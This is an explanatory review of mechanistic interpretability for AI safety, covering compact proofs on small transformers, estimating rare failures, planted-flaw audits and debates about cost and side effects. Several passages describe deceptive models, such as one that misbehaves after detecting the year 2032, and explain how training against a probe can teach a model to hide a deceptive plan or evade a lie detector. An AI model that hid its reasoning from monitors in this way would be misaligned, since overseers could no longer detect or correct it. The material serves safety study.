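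"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studied 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Testing all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ operations per model. The explanation is that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. For instance, 61 gets about 77% of the attention split between 61 and 60.

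For the input (5, 20, 60, 8), the model should answer 60. The 5 and the 20 draw some attention away from the 60, but a mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse one would do alone. So if the model is right when 5 is the only number besides 60 and 8, and right when 20 is, it must also be right when both appear. The researchers therefore only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the model gives its answer) and one other. This proof took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than trying every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

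Even shorter proofs kept only the main pattern in the head's attention, which is that larger numbers get more of it, and assumed the rest did as much harm as possible. They needed roughly a sixteenth as many operations, but the best guaranteed only 70%, and some guaranteed almost nothing. The guarantees were usually stronger for models that followed the main pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation for accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how researchers found it.

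The results show that understanding a model can replace a great deal of testing. But a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still leaves almost 800,000 inputs on which the model might fail. The researchers also had an exact definition of success. To prove that a language model never deceives anyone, they would need a mathematical definition of deception and of the situations the model might encounter. Producing those definitions may be as big an obstacle to proving safety as the size of the model.

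### Why the errors accumulate

A transformer multiplies several matrices to calculate attention. Gross and colleagues found a simple approximation for each one, with only a small error. They didn't know how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst case in their proof. The total error in that case was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

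More layers make this worse. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, $K$ the most by which a layer can magnify earlier errors, and $\delta$ the new error that each layer adds. Then

$$\varepsilon_\ell = K\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta$$

If $K$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error limit is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and 102 after ten. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points. If every score could be off by 1.5, the runner-up could tie with it, so the proof fails at the fourth layer even if the real errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

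### Later proofs

Since 2024, researchers have extended compact proofs to a few more small networks, including the card-shuffling ones that Wu and colleagues studied. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) returned to the networks that do clock arithmetic and explained their MLP as a way of approximating an integral. Earlier researchers had explained most of the algorithm but not the MLP's part in it. Others had described the MLP by listing its output for every input, but such a list is no shorter than the behaviour it describes, and the method can't work for larger networks.

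People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but uses one list of features for several layers. The method gave a meaningful guarantee for one MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from features acting on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. A change to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, so some of the error is avoidable.

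*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works on ordinary pretrained transformers by proving much less. For a given input, it guarantees that an attention pattern, such as which tokens a head attends to most, will stay the same under all sufficiently small changes to that input. An auditor could use this to check whether an observation was a fluke of one exact prompt, but it would not help with a trigger that looks nothing like the prompt.

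### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help to estimate the typical effect of errors instead of assuming the worst. ARC, which funded their work, is trying to use a model's weights, rather than tests, to estimate how often it will fail. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests may never trigger the failure. Even if the tests resemble real use, passing a million of them would only establish, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At a billion uses a day, that could still mean 3,000 failures daily.

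*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that a network's average output can be estimated better without running any inputs through it than by testing it on samples. The method calculates how averages, correlations and similar statistics change from one layer to the next. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its estimates were in some cases more than 100 times better than those from sampling with the same amount of computation, and the advantage was larger for rarer events. But these networks were untrained and had random weights.

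Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC's researchers more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They also put substantial effort into a 432-weight network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what several of its neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. Readers have since explained more of its neurons.

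ARC hopes eventually to estimate a powerful model's chance of catastrophic failure without seeing any failures, and then to train the model to lower that chance. In *returning to arc*, ARC's director says it is very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but puts the chance that finding these explanations is practical below 50%. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

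### What a modest claim should state

Until such methods work, developers can still report honestly on a search that finds nothing. Barez and colleagues want them to state how much they examined, which tools they used, and what those tools tend to miss. For example, auditors might report that they found no deception circuit among the connections in the top 10% by estimated effect, rather than that none exists. They should also report whether they searched the model itself or a stand-in, which inputs they used, and which behavioural tests they ran.

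It would be at least as useful to know how well the search has worked before. Developers could plant flaws in copies of the model and ask a separate team to find them. The share the team finds depends on both how much of the model it covers and how well it recognises danger, so the developers don't have to define what "30% of the computation" means. If the developers run a behavioural check on the same copies, they can also count how often both checks miss the same flaw.

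Suppose a team finds 40 of 50 planted circuits, raises no false alarms on 50 clean copies, and then finds nothing when it runs the same search on the real model with coding prompts. Someone who had put the chance of a deception circuit that affects coding at 10% could lower it to about 2%. That lower estimate is reasonable only if a circuit that arose in ordinary training would be as easy to find as a planted one, so the team's report should also state this assumption.

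## Is interpretability research worth its cost, and can it do harm?

Planting flaws in models and searching for them takes people and computing power that could go to other safety work, even if every explanation the search produces is true. Critics also worry that interpretability helps companies build stronger models, that it makes people feel safer than they are, and that developers will make the tools unreliable by training models on the tools' output.

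### People and money

In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël thought that too many newcomers to AI safety were choosing interpretability. That June, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an advanced training programme, were about it. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many people as its other hackathons. He had steered many students towards the field himself and was trying to stop. He wanted more newcomers to work instead on governance, tests for dangerous abilities, or ways to keep models' written reasoning readable.

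These figures are for beginners, and Charbel-Raphaël was less sure about senior researchers. Richard Ngo, who disagreed strongly with his post, accepted that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on interpretability.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has later but rougher figures, since its writers spent only about two hours on each topic. It estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse engineering, 50 to 100 on SAEs and similar methods, and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. The estimates for eleven of its interpretability topics add up to between 310 and 730 people, though some people are probably counted more than once. More than 500 work on adjusting models' behaviour through training. Interpretability is therefore a large part of safety research, but it has not displaced the rest. Safety teams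 of all kinds make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five big AI companies in the review, so moving people between safety topics may matter less than the total number working on safety.

Funding for interpretability has changed more than staff numbers. Less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised $50 million from investors that included Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, as Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced. That summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches, OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times and considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes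 How AI ‘Thinks’*.

Venture investors would probably not have spent this money on AI governance instead, so it is a poor measure of what other safety work has lost, and skilled people are a better one. Barez and colleagues also point to computing power, since training the kind of stand-in network used for the Dallas circuit can take thousands of GPU-hours even for a model with 9 billion weights. They recommend estimating, before any large investment, how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same resources.

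Rohin Shah, whom Charbel-Raphaël quotes, doubts that even an accurate audit would help much. A model that passes would have been fine without the audit. If a model fails, its developers hold it back, but a less careful company may release one that is just as dangerous. Shah's argument leaves out the possibility that developers use the audit to repair the model, or that its findings persuade other companies to slow down. Charbel-Raphaël thinks there are more direct ways to persuade them. He notes that a short public statement on AI risk had already done more for cooperation than he expects interpretability ever to do.

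Potts, who defends interpretability research, says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would have large teams of people and AI systems try to expose its weaknesses. In the near term, he would rely on these teams for his main risk assessments. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. He and Charbel-Raphaël therefore roughly agree on what to rely on today.

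### Helping to build stronger models

One of Charbel-Raphaël's examples is the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as though they came from the last layer, to show its best prediction so far. If a 40-layer model's top prediction has settled on "Austin" by layer 20, engineers can stop there and save about half the computation. Charbel-Raphaël points to a paper that speeds up models with a very similar method, though it does not cite the logit lens. Nobody had built a deception monitor from the logit lens. He also says that the discovery of induction heads led to better network designs.

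He expects this pattern to continue because speed and accuracy are easy to measure and safety is not. He also quotes another reason from Peter Barnett, who had doubted that interpretability would help capabilities much. Engineers have mostly improved models by trying changes and keeping what worked. Each trial gets more expensive as models do, so companies may turn to interpretability to make better guesses about which changes will work.

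Potts has a longer list of such cases and counts them as successes. Induction heads inspired H3 and BASED, two alternatives to the standard transformer. Studies of how transformers keep track of word order showed the limits of early methods and led to ones that helped make today's very long inputs possible. He wants the field to "book some more concrete wins" of this kind. Charbel-Raphaël considers the same link between induction heads and new designs a drawback.

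Neither measures how much sooner stronger models arrived as a result. Potts's word-order example is probably the most important, but it did not come from circuits or SAEs, and he calls it interpretability only "in a broad sense". The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for a large effect is weak.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" gives another reason to doubt that interpretability adds much to capabilities. Sutton argues that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs that rely on human insight. If that holds here, any gains from interpretability will not last. Potts answers that the new ways of tracking word order built in no human knowledge about language, and that they removed an obstacle that more computing power alone would not have removed. If he is right, interpretability's contribution to capabilities could last, which would strengthen Charbel-Raphaël's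 concern.

It may be impossible to do interpretability research that helps only with safety. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that looking inside AI systems will reveal "an incredible mess", and warns that the reasoning people need to turn that mess into an AI they can aim will also have other uses. Nate Soares has asked interpretability researchers to keep results private if they could significantly advance the most capable systems.

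Barez and colleagues also describe direct misuse. If researchers publish the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, attackers with access to the model can write requests that don't activate that circuit. Methods for correcting a fact inside a model can just as easily insert a false one. Barez and colleagues suggest warning developers before publishing and sometimes withholding details, but they oppose general secrecy because outsiders need to check the work. That seems right for most findings, given how often later researchers have corrected published explanations. The case for secrecy is better when a result would clearly make models more capable but would do little to help people check them.

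### Reassurance and image

Charbel-Raphaël once spent five hours studying induction heads and felt afterward that he understood transformers much better. He did, but he was no closer to any guarantee about them. Barez and colleagues think this kind of false confidence may be the field's most insidious risk.

Developers can also keep trusting a tool after it has stopped working, because a failed steering vector, for example, produces no error message. A vector that reduces toxic language on standard tests may fail on new slang or in another language, and a monitor may miss dangerous activations for similar reasons. Barez and colleagues want developers to keep measuring how well their tools work in real use, and to have the system give cautious answers when a safeguard fails.

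There is little evidence about how often interpretability has misled anyone responsible for a real model. In the prompt experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, internal tools sometimes misled the AI agents, but those agents were not deciding whether to release a model. The Sonnet 4.5 audit made Anthropic *less* confident in its test results.

Charbel-Raphaël makes a related charge of "safety washing". He suspects that some safety research at the big labs exists to make their work on more powerful AI look legitimate, and says this isn't specific to interpretability. Research papers can hardly settle an accusation about motives. He also complains of a double standard, which is easier to check. In 2023, researchers found attacks that worked against leading chat models, and did so without explaining anything about the models' internals. He thinks the safety community would have "go[ne] wild"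 if interpretability researchers had produced the same result.

Potts gives an example of interpretability being used less than its reputation suggests. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI traced the causes through informal analysis, then changed the model's training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, none of this involved analysing the model's circuits or activations. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to. The later Sonnet 4.5 audit partly qualifies as one.

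A company could respond to the charge by saying, before an audit, which internal findings would delay a release. If no finding would delay it, the audit may still teach the company something, but it gives outsiders little reason to feel reassured.

### Training on what the tools report

Developers could use a tool that detects deception to train a model, penalising the model whenever the tool raises an alarm. Charbel-Raphaël quotes a well-known warning against this: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

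For example, suppose a model's activations are two numbers, and a probe reads only the first. A deceptive plan represented as (2, 0) scores 2. Training that penalises this score can bring it down to zero by removing the plan, or by moving it to (0, 2), where later layers can still use it but the probe can't detect it. The penalty is zero in both cases, so it doesn't favour removing the plan over hiding it.

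The harm from training against an interpretability tool depends on how often each outcome happens. Suppose that 50% of trained models are honest, 40% are deceptive and caught by the tool, and 10% are deceptive and missed. If developers discard every model the tool catches and train again, 10 of every 60 models that pass are deceptive, or 17%. If they instead penalise the models it catches, some become honest and others learn to evade it. With an even split, 70% of models are honest and 30% are deceptive, and all of them pass. The penalty produces more honest models, but a model that passes is more likely to be deceptive than if developers had discarded the caught models, and the tool no longer catches any deceptive models. The penalty leaves a smaller share of deceptive models among those that pass only if fewer than one in six of the penalised models learn to evade the tool.

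Throwing models away is expensive, and the 17% figure depends on each new attempt being independent of the last. Charlie Steiner, another critic whom Charbel-Raphaël quotes, objects that developers who retrain a model without understanding what went wrong are likely to get the same result.

Arb Research's list of 2025 work includes *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, which found that training a model with a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. The list also includes a paper by OpenAI researchers on monitoring models' written reasoning, which warns of "promoting obfuscation". Nanda's early list of uses for interpretability included using its tools to train models. He suggested that a tool might help even if a model could fool it, provided that fooling it was harder than behaving well.

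The argument became more practical in 2026, when Goodfire began to promote "intentional design", which uses interpretability to shape models during training. According to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, this started a debate among safety researchers about whether the approach compromises interpretability as an independent check.

"Training on interpretability" can mean different things, though. When Anthropic's researchers used an internal tool to trace Opus 4.6's language mix-ups to badly translated examples, the obvious fix was to correct the data, which put no direct pressure on the model to hide anything from the tool. Penalizing activations at every training step creates a lot of that pressure. Developers who want to use such penalties could keep a second tool out of training and use it only for the final check, much as Amodei recommends. This works only if a model that learns to evade the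 first tool does not also evade the second.

### Must research say in advance what it is for?

Some defenders think that counting costs and benefits this way is wrong for a young science, which was the point of Ngo's comparison with electricity. Charbel-Raphaël thinks the comparison would excuse any project, but Ngo looks for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers can get quick feedback from reality. Plenty of research fails that test, so his argument doesn't excuse every project, though it also doesn't show that the discoveries will help with safety.

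Even people who want basic science disagree about whether interpretability is the best way to do it. One commenter on the post argued that anyone who wants a general theory of deep learning should work on one directly, starting from existing candidates such as the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of what very wide networks learn. Interpretability would then supply cases that the theory fails to explain. Another commenter replied that it has already supplied a striking one, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello that forms an internal picture of the board and uses it to predict moves. Most current theories would not have predicted this. Both positions still need people who look inside networks.

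Potts argues for theory by pointing to other fields. Engineers who build tall structures need a model of the wind, and epidemiologists need genetics. He says it is reasonable to doubt a new theory, but doubting theories in general is a bad long-term bet. He also lists subjects that people once dismissed as useless, such as number theory before modern encryption, and neural networks. The list is encouraging but weak evidence, because it leaves out the dismissed subjects that never became useful.

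Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected work and wants some of the field to do it, though its members disagree about how much. The team thinks researchers now do too much of it, mainly because they enjoy it, but admits that this is hard to judge. Arb Research estimates that about three times as many people work on reverse engineering as on the pragmatic approach, which fits the team's impression.

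One of the pragmatists' favourite results, the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment, came from a five-person Anthropic team that works differently from them. Its members tend to pick a strange behaviour and follow their curiosity until they understand it. The team's leader, Jack Lindsey, finds measurable tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help along the way. Google DeepMind's team calls this group unusually successful and doubts that most researchers could copy it. If they are right, the disagreement is about which researchers should be free to explore, which is hard to decide by rule.

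Potts would also like the field to "diversify away from AI safety" into areas such as linguistics and cognitive science. If other fields paid for more of the basic work, much of the complaint about opportunity cost would disappear, although the complaint about capabilities would not.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

More evidence could settle some of these questions. Researchers can measure how often models learn to evade an interpretability tool when its output is used to train them. They could also give two groups of auditors the same model, let only one group use interpretability tools, and see which group is more often confident but wrong. Measuring how much interpretability research speeds up AI progress is harder, but they could at least trace which design changes in leading models came from it.

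The date when very powerful AI arrives is also a question of fact, though people have to act before they know the answer. Arb Research records that leaders of three big labs expected AI research to be fully automated at dates from mid-2027 to 2035. Suppose a basic-science project needs ten years and has a 10% chance of success, and there is a 30% chance that dangerous systems take longer than that to arrive. A success is then useful only 3% of the time, so it has to be worth about 33 times as much as a project that is sure to help now. If the chance of having ten years is 70%, it has to be worth about 14 times as much. (This assumes that the research goes at today's speed. AI agents that can run interpretability tools by themselves, which Barez and colleagues describe, might shorten the ten years.)

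So a large disagreement about dates changes the answer by a factor of a little over two, while lowering the chance of success from 10% to 1% changes it by a factor of ten, and that chance can only be estimated. Google DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving SAEs lower priority, and a month later Amodei called for more work on interpretability, as AI Frontiers pointed out. Both had seen much the same results. Nanda told Wiblin that his own view had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".
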